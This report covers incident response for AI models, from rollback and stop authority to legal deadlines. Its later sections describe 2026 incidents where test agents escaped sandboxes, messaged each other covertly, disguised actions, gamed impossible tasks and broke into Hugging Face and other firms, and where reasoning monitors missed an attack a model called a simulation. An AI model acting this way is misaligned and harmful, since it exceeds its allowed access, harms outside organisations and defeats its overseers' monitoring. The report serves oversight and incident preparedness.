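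| High | Advice that could injure people, or an agent deleting customers' files | The lead on duty, within the hour | Roll back, or disable the feature |
| Medium | One account sending spam | A reviewer, the same day | Restrict the account |
| Low | Replies that are slightly too long | The product team | Repair in the next update |

Staff should set an incident's severity level based on its worst plausible explanation and lower it later if the facts allow. A single report may look minor only because nobody has searched for others.

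A numerical trigger starts a response when a count reaches a limit. Suppose reviewers of the example service normally confirm four cases of a failure each hour. Chance alone would produce 12 or more in an hour about once every six weeks, so 12 is a reasonable limit. If the failure became five times as common, the count would reach 12 within an hour 98% of the time. Real rates vary more than this calculation assumes, so the developer should check the limit against the old model's records.

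The plan also has to define what a percentage threshold is a percentage of. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a model starts giving irrelevant answers to about 15% of requests, and an automatic limit restricts the service when users mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. But people see only a tenth of the bad answers, because the rest go to software. If the 3% refers to all responses, users could mark at most 1.5% at first, and the limit would take effect only when the failure had spread to 30% of requests, which takes another hour in the story. If the 3% refers to responses that people see, the limit would take effect almost immediately.

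Qualitative triggers cover events too serious or too unusual for a numerical threshold. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of demonstrable evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. One case is enough to call an emergency meeting, restrict the current model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation. A developer could also add a general trigger for unforeseen problems, such as two experienced reviewers independently asking for a halt.

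### Who may stop a model

In the same invented case, the failure begins between 1 and 2 a.m., and by 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader shuts the model down without further approval, which the plan allows because the risk is high, many customers are affected and the cause is unknown. Without that rule, the leader would have had to choose between waking people for approval and exceeding their own authority.

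The framework describes a model from manufacturing, though it doesn't recommend how to divide authority. Any worker on Toyota's production line can pull the "Andon cord" to pause production, and Amazon lets customer service staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. An AI developer could let any lead on duty stop a feature or roll back a model, and require a more senior person to approve its return. A mistaken stop would then last only until that person had reviewed it. The company would also have to promise not to punish staff for honest mistakes, or few would use the power.

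Software should make the decision when people would be too slow. For example, a filter has to block instructions for a weapon automatically, because stopping the model after a user has received them is too late. Automatically shutting down a whole service is riskier. If user ratings could trigger a shutdown, a group of users could cause one deliberately by marking good answers as bad. It would be safer for the ratings to alert a person, who decides whether to stop the service.

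The plan should also cover a failure of the safeguards. If a classifier stops working, the service can either return an error or let the model answer unchecked. Anthropic says it would treat a period of unchecked harmful answers as somewhat worse than one when a universal jailbreak was available. Returning errors is therefore better for severe harms, even though honest users will complain.

### Returning to an earlier version

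Rollback is quick for a hosted model because the developer controls the servers and can send new requests to the previous version without users having to install anything. This is easiest early in a staged rollout, when most users still have the previous version and it is already running on enough machines. After full release, the developer may have to load that version again, and OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o took about 24 hours. Changing the model's standing instructions can reduce the harm in the meantime.

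The developer needs to save the old model's standing instructions, tool settings and classifiers along with the model and restore them together, since a classifier tuned to the new model's activations may not work on the old one. If a cloud company hosts its own copy of the model, the contract should set a deadline for the company to switch back.

An earlier version of the model may have the same fault. In O'Brien and colleagues' story, an apparent hack turns out to be the model taking over other users' requests to gain computing power. The developer refuses to restore any earlier model until it has tested whether that model could do the same. If attackers have found a new jailbreak, an older model may be even easier to break. The plan therefore needs an alternative to restoring an old version, such as keeping the current model but removing the tool or topic involved.

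Rollback also doesn't undo what an agent has already done, and some of its tasks will be half finished. The developer has to decide in advance whether the old version continues those tasks or leaves them for the user.

None of these measures work on downloaded copies of a model, because those run on other people's computers. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Leaked weights create the same problem, so a developer's ability to roll back a hosted model depends partly on keeping its weights secure.

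### Customers who depend on the system

Stopping a model can also cause harm. If hospitals or emergency services have built it into their work, withdrawing it could endanger people. Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, but few other products depended on those models yet.

For these customers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest agreeing on a fallback before launch, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. The developer could also keep a list of safety-critical customers who retain access when everyone else loses it. In another of their invented cases, a developer facing a wave of attacks considers leaving approved customers connected, but decides against it because the attackers could break into those accounts. Exempting customers also makes no sense if the model's advice is itself the danger.

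A contract that promises near-continuous service puts pressure on the developer to restart a dangerous model. The contract can exclude emergency restrictions from that promise and state what refunds customers will get. The developer also needs a contact list ordered by urgency, with safety-critical customers first, other businesses next and individual subscribers last.

### Preserving evidence

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early-stage proposal posted on a forum for criticism, devotes the first six hours to saving evidence before anyone settles on an explanation. Staff would secure the logs, record the model version, save the full sequence of prompts and outputs, and restrict who can change these records. They would write down what they observed separately from what they think it means. Xiyue argues that the company has the fastest access to the evidence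 but is also under commercial and reputational pressure to reach a conclusion too quickly.

For the example service, staff should also save the standing instructions, the monitors' settings and the results of any tools the model used. Someone needs the authority to suspend automatic deletion of the affected conversations, with limits on who can access them and a date for reviewing the suspension. Privacy staff should agree to this before an incident, because the logs may otherwise be deleted while they are still deciding.

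The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, says that record keeping has to start before an incident. It explains that relevant information is often scattered and may be overwritten before the developer learns of the incident.

### How long repairs take

A rollback gives the developer time for a repair. In Anthropic's plan, adjusting its classifiers to deal with a jailbreak can often take 1 to 10 days, while an attack that reveals a fundamental weakness may require new defences that take weeks to months. Anthropic's choice of repair depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, what the repair would cost and how much the repair would inconvenience honest users.

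Anthropic can create a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another one to two hours, but putting it into production sometimes takes days. A developer that wants to make this repair faster should therefore practise releasing a classifier before an incident.

The training method comes from Peng and colleagues' *Rapid Response* (2024), which studied how to adapt safeguards from a few examples of an attack. A language model writes many variations of a reported jailbreak, and the developer trains the classifier on them so that it learns to recognise the method as well as the particular prompt.

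Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier system. It split the prompts by date, trained on variations of the earlier half and tested on the later half. This is the test mentioned above, in which the training cut successful attacks about twentyfold but increased false alarms. Splitting by date imitates real use fairly well, because a developer has only past attacks to learn from. However, both halves came from the same exercise, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones more than a new attacker's would. Anthropic expects some attacks to get round such repairs entirely.

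Repair time also affects how much of the time a working jailbreak is available. If a new one becomes public every N days on average and each works for R days before it is repaired, one is available for roughly R/N of the time, provided they don't overlap. Anthropic expects highly effective public jailbreaks to be available for at most 1 day in every 5 to 10. It could meet that expectation with a new jailbreak every 5 to 10 days if repairs take one day, but only every 50 to 100 days if they take ten. R also includes the time before Anthropic hears of the jailbreak, which better training won't shorten.

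### Conditions for restoring service

The plan needs a separate rule for restoring a model, because customers will be asking for it and the engineers who repaired it will want to believe that the repair works. O'Brien and colleagues call for extensive testing, ideally with outside auditors, and an extremely high bar for any model that has shown it could cause a catastrophe, which might mean that some models never return.

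For a lesser failure, the plan can require staff to identify the cause, reproduce the failure on the old version, show that the same test doesn't reproduce it on the repaired version, and check that the repair hasn't created new problems. The repaired model should then go back to an early rollout stage, with a monitor for that failure. If staff never find the cause, passing the test is much weaker evidence that the repair worked, because they can't tell whether they tested the right conditions.

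### Legal reporting deadlines

Investigations often take longer than the law allows for a first report, so the plan must specify who will file that report while the cause is still unknown. The EU has two sets of deadlines. One set, in Article 73 of the AI Act, covers high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or education, once the Act's rules for them apply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* summarise the Article 73 time limits.

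The EU AI Act requires reports on the most capable general-purpose models only "without undue delay" (*Recital 115*). The code of practice adds exact deadlines. The code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign it must show in another way that they meet the Act's requirements, according to Zhang and colleagues. The table draws on three summaries of the code: ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The entries for the two states come from the legal texts. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

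| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline for the first report | If the cause is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 if someone may have died because of it; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Send an incomplete report and add to it later |
| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware that its model caused the harm, or may reasonably be suspected of it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; up to 15 for other serious harm | Report, update every 4 weeks, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
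| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Send a short, plain description and amend it later |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to believe so reasonably | 72 hours; 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Send a short, plain description and amend it later |

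New York's reporting deadline is the hardest to manage because the countdown can start before anyone has formally decided that an incident occurred. If an engineer learns the decisive facts at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the report is due by 5 p.m. on Monday. The incident log should therefore record when each important fact arrived and who received it. The law also requires large developers to give the state an ordered list of three contacts, and it is sensible to include such a list in the internal plan too.

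The two states define a critical safety incident in the same way, and far more narrowly than the EU defines a serious one. Their definition includes death or injury caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception counts even if nobody is hurt, and it could happen during internal deployment, so the reporting plan has to be ready before the public launch.

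If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not meet California's definition. It would presumably be a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, with a five-day deadline. A developer that planned only for California could miss that deadline.

Freshfields explains that Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The safest approach is to redirect users to the old version and keep an untouched copy of the faulty one.

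Companies may hesitate to report an event they don't yet understand. The code says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this will always hold in practice. A first report can separate what staff have observed from what they suspect, which makes later corrections easier to explain.

### A rehearsal: six hours after launch

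Staff can test a plan by working through an invented incident while an organiser reveals new facts. Suppose the example service starts sending 10% of its traffic to an updated model at 9 a.m. The first report arrives at 3 p.m., after about 250,000 conversations.

| Time | New fact | What the plan should already say |
|---|---|---|
| 3:00 p.m. | A pharmacist reports that the model recommended ten times the correct dose of a child's medicine | Reports of possible injury go straight to the lead on duty |
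| 3:10 | The lead doesn't answer the phone | A named deputy takes over after ten minutes |
| 3:30 | The same question produces the wrong dose in 3 of 10 attempts with the new model and in none of 10 with the old one | The deputy sets the level to high, saves the evidence and orders a rollback |
| 4:00 | The company's own app has the old version back, but a cloud platform is still running the new one | Whom to call at the platform, and its deadline for switching |
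| 4:15 | A clinic's software company asks to keep the new version because it is faster | No exemptions when the model's advice is the danger |
| 6:30 | Reviewers find five wrong doses | Who contacts those users tonight, and in what words |
| 10:00 a.m. the next day | A parent writes that a child is in hospital after following one of the answers | Legal staff record the time and check each reporting rule |

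Giving the deputy authority to roll back the model reduces the number of wrong answers users receive. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is about a child's dose and the new model gets 1 in 50 of these wrong, it makes the five errors in six hours. Waiting 18 hours for a senior manager to approve the rollback would add about 15 more errors, or 150 if every user had the new model.

If staff had tried 50 other dosing questions at 3:30 instead of the pharmacist's own, they would have had a 36% chance of seeing no errors and might have wrongly dismissed the report. The old model's ten correct answers are also weak evidence by themselves, since a model that gave the wrong dose in a quarter of attempts would still get all ten right about 6% of the time. Its months of use are a better reason to trust it, provided someone searches the records from that period for the same mistake.

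Finding the affected users takes more work than the rollback. A search returns 250 conversations about children's doses, and the service's nine reviewers need a little over two hours to read them at five minutes each. This delays their review of other alerts, so the plan has to specify which ones they must still read during that time.

The pharmacist noticed the error, so the developer knew of no injury at 3 p.m. After the parent's message, the developer had reason to suspect serious harm to a person's health. If the EU code applies, the developer would probably have to report within 15 days of that message. The case would not meet California's or New York's definition, because it involves neither catastrophic risk nor loss of control. The developer should still warn the other users the first evening, since their children may be about to take the medicine.

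The developer then needs to set a target error rate for the repair. A program can compare the model's doses with a medical reference, so testing is quick. If the repaired model answers 3,000 varied questions correctly, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 error in 1,000. At full traffic the service gets 10,000 such questions a day, so it could still give ten wrong doses daily. If the model answers 30,000 test questions correctly, the upper bound falls to one wrong dose a day. The developer may decide that even one is too many and have the model refer questions about children's doses to a pharmacist.

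In this rehearsal, the cause is obvious and the old version works. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend training staff to handle behaviour that nobody has identified in advance, and giving them temporary measures to use while they investigate. In a second rehearsal, the organiser could tell staff only that complaints have doubled since noon, that the old version has the same problem and that the logs for the past hour are missing.

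## What have real incidents shown about plans made in advance?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. No customers were using the models in those tests. Both companies later published dated accounts, so we can measure how long they took to notice the break-ins, stop them and tell the people affected.

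### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a test called ExploitGym. In the test, a model has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They used flaws in a shared internal server to exchange messages and reach the internet, then searched Hugging Face's systems for information that might help them pass.

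The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and, in most cases, on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

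Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The date on which Hugging Face cut off access comes from the blogger Dubach.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff let the hacking test continue |
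| 4 and 5 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared server, and staff find that agents had taken control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests on a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
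| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

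On 19 July, agents set off an alert at OpenAI by attacking the company's own research systems. This activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would have had no alert to investigate. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack, because the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its records.

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Each company held part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker within a day of comparing it. An incident plan could therefore require staff to search their own logs whenever another organisation reports an attack by an unidentified AI agent.

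The attack on OpenAI's own systems shows that staff who read alerts of this kind the next morning would be too late. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began to stop the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a machine in OpenAI's research cluster. At Hugging Face, agents had gone from one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

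### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models attacked real organisations during tests in which they had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests.

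In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 took several hundred rows of data from a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the registry's security software removed it. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

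| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | The earliest of the three cases described above occurs |
| Thursday 23 July | Anthropic begins its search and stops all its hacking tests |
| Friday 24 July | It has identified the three cases |
| Monday 27 July | It notifies the organisations affected, but cannot reach one of them |
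| Thursday 30 July | It publishes its account |
| August | It finds the January case while collecting records for METR |

Before July, Anthropic generally had software review only a sample of its test records, after the tests had finished. The three cases involved six of the 141,006 runs it searched, about 1 in 23,500. A random 10% sample of those runs would have had a 53% chance of missing all six. Each of the six runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had time to interrupt the attacks.

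The search in July missed the January case because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched much more widely. According to its later assessment, a simple first check covered about 481 million records and passed 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, to Claude for a closer look. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Two-stage monitoring can help with investigations as well as daily traffic, but a clean result applies only to the records included in the search.

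### How the delays compare

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
| From break-in to the developer's knowledge | 9 days | Up to about 3 months |
| From the developer's knowledge to telling those affected | Same day | 3 days, and longer for one organisation |
| From the developer's knowledge to a public announcement | 1 day | 6 days |

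The January case took the longest to come to light, at about seven months. The attack on Hugging Face was discovered sooner, partly because it was so large. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from it. Anthropic's models used basic techniques against smaller targets, and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. Those organisations had no reason to replace stolen passwords until Anthropic told them.

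Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to notify the organisations. The delay made little difference for a break-in that happened in April, but it could have mattered if a model had just stolen passwords. A plan should name someone who can contact affected organisations at weekends.

In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticises Anthropic's detection more generally, arguing that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic had already pointed out that it found them through a proactive review. Both points are fair. Anthropic searched without waiting for a complaint, but it started two days after a competitor announced a similar failure, and none of its own monitors had raised an alarm.

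Tests also have no users to complain about a model's behaviour. When OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, users' reactions helped reveal the problem within days. In a test, the developer's monitors or an outside victim would have to notice the problem instead.

### Monitoring that begins at launch

Monitoring that began at public release would have missed all of these incidents. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never going to be released. Its agents had started leaving messages for one another during training, two months before the attack.

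Both companies already monitored some internal work, but OpenAI's hacking tests combined the most dangerous tasks with some of the weakest monitoring. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), monitors that read models' written reasoning covered most internal use of coding agents and many training runs, but not the hacking tests in which the incident occurred. OpenAI had also turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do without them.

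Anthropic had prepared for a related danger months before anyone there knew of the break-ins. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April, when staff judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic correctly forecast that more capable agents would need stronger controls, but it says the work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

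Monitoring should therefore start as soon as a model can run commands or use a network, including in training and on a partner's computers. When a test deliberately removes safeguards, the developer needs extra monitoring to replace them.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs three times before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed some and failed to act on others.

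In late May, about six weeks before the attack, a team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The team needed only a rule about whom to tell, not a better monitor, to pass that information on.

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and also found that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Knowing the source may have reassured them, since the test was meant to involve hacking, but the agents had gone beyond what it allowed. OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, so outsiders can't judge how reasonable the decision seemed at the time.

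On 5 July, OpenAI staff opened a security incident and took the server offline. They removed the known weakness and restarted the tests on 7 July. About a day later, agents used a different flaw to get back on the internet. OpenAI had repaired the server without dealing with the reason agents kept attacking it. A rule requiring staff to find the cause first could have delayed the restart.

### Would OpenAI's customer safeguards have stopped the attack?

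OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is a narrower claim than saying they would have prevented it. OpenAI's evidence, with a related claim about its newer internal monitoring, is as follows:

- Its classifiers for dangerous hacking would have flagged the models' answers in ExploitGym.
- In preliminary experiments, the standing instructions and software from its public products could make models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure they were not supposed to touch.
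- Auto-review, the model that checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested.
- The reasoning monitor that OpenAI now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The classifier result is weak evidence because ExploitGym tasks require hacking. A classifier could flag every answer without distinguishing an attack on the intended target from an attack on Hugging Face. The result does suggest that a customer would have struggled to get the public product to carry out such an attack. But OpenAI could not have left the classifier on and still measured its models' full hacking ability.

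The experiment with standing instructions is more relevant, but it doesn't show what would have happened with a large group. If 700 agents joined the attack, a reduction of more than a hundredfold would leave fewer than seven. One agent found the Hugging Face passwords and shared them with the rest, so even a few might have been enough. But far fewer agents would have been looking for weaknesses and sharing what they found, so the attack might never have started. To tell these possibilities apart, an experiment would need many agents working at once.

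The result for the reasoning monitor benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. Success on the same incident is therefore a poor guide to how the monitor would do on the next one. OpenAI also gives no false positive rate. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they let the test continue after receiving an alert on 27 June.

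A comparable experiment by Anthropic had mixed results. Its new live monitors, which can block actions before they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents. The hacking classifiers from one of its public models would have blocked all three main cases, and those from its coding product would have blocked two. But new offline monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. A monitor that relies on written reasoning can repeat the model's mistake, so OpenAI's result needs testing on cases where the model gives an innocent explanation.

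No outside organisation appears to have published a test of OpenAI's claim. METR thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but this was outside the scope of its investigation. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its contents.

### Forecasts, detection and authority

| Improvement | Effect at OpenAI | Effect at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
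| Better forecast | Fewer impossible tasks, so fewer agents looking for ways to cheat | Advance warning of how models behave when a supposed simulation is real |
| Faster detection | An alert before the attack on Hugging Face | A chance to interrupt each attack within hours |
| Clearer authority | An end to the tests on 27 June, or no restart on 7 July | Little, because nobody had seen a warning |

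OpenAI could have forecast part of the problem without any usage data. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them would have taken away a major reason to cheat, but it would also have made the test less useful. Some of them may be solvable but very difficult, and those are the ones that reveal a new model's abilities. A better solution might be to let agents report that a task seems impossible and give them credit when they are right.

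Forecasting that agents would organise themselves into a group of hundreds was much harder. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of such a group attacking without authorisation. But by late May a team had seen an agent communicate with another, so the company no longer needed to forecast that agents would do so.

At Anthropic, the failure was common once the right situation arose. In a later simulation based on Mythos 5's test, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. If a test before release had produced the same rate, three attempts would have had a 99% chance of revealing the problem. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that combined signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so thousands more runs of its existing tests would not have helped. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions in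 about 30% of simulations, although Anthropic is unsure how well these results apply to real systems.

A simpler precaution, checking before each test that the computers could not reach the internet, would have prevented Anthropic's incidents without any forecast of the models' behaviour. The same check would have been less reliable at OpenAI, because its agents found previously unknown flaws in the software that was supposed to contain them.

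Clearer authority to stop the tests would probably have helped OpenAI most, because its staff already had the evidence they needed two weeks before the attack. Faster detection matters more for Anthropic, where nobody could decide to stop because nobody knew there was a problem.

### The pauses and the new rules

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Four days later, it found and shut down another version from the same family, which shows why a developer needs a complete list of running models to be sure it has stopped one. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Nolan (2026). During the pause, OpenAI moved staff to security and safety but did not say how many. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still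 on hold on 26 August.

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers all tool use. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve a restart, and it eventually wants software to shut down the most serious cases automatically.

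On 19 July, this rule could have stopped the tests about five hours earlier. Its effect on 27 June is less certain, because staff might have called the alert false once they traced it to a hacking test. The rule should specify that crossing a security boundary counts as a real case, whatever the agent was trying to do. If the monitors have low precision, OpenAI would also have to interrupt a lot of harmless work to follow the rule.

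Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models for longer than internal ones, and had resumed both by the end of August. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most had resumed by then, but some were still on hold pending a manual review or a better classifier.

During the pause, Anthropic built a live monitor for its tests. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to take precautions, including checking that the test environment is sealed, confirming that each task has a solution, and telling the model which systems it may attack. Anthropic advises partners to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because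 a model that finds the second sentence is false may doubt everything else it has been told.

### Do early disclosure and pauses show that the plans worked?

There is a reasonable case that plans made in advance work. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, informed the public a day later, and let outside researchers read more than a thousand unredacted records of its agents' work. Anthropic announced break-ins that the victims had not noticed. Both companies delayed valuable work, and neither reported any effect on its customers' data. OpenAI's openness also led directly to Anthropic's search, which no internal monitor could have prompted.

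This is good evidence for the parts of the plans that apply after a company recognises an incident. The evidence is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and told law enforcement before OpenAI came forward. But disclosure and a pause in August could not make up for the warnings OpenAI had missed since May. OpenAI accepts that some of those warnings should have led to a faster response.

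Early disclosure also carries the risk that companies will explain an incident before they understand it. On 30 July, Anthropic said its cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' behaviour. It later concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. The early announcement was still worthwhile because it let others check their own tests, but Anthropic could have published the dates and events first and left the explanation for later.

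An outside investigation could test the plans better, but METR's investigation at OpenAI was too limited to do so. The investigators had six days at the company's offices, and OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information. The investigation did not cover the May warnings, OpenAI's own response or its planned changes. Because there was so much to read, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. They were also unsure whether every record was intact. About 7% of the records they examined contained actions that an agent had disguised, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot.

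METR has since said that a full investigation of causes would need access to all the models involved, complete records, interviews with staff and the ability to search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR that will initially last eight weeks, with access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. METR's 5 November report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research is separate from the investigation of the break-ins, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.
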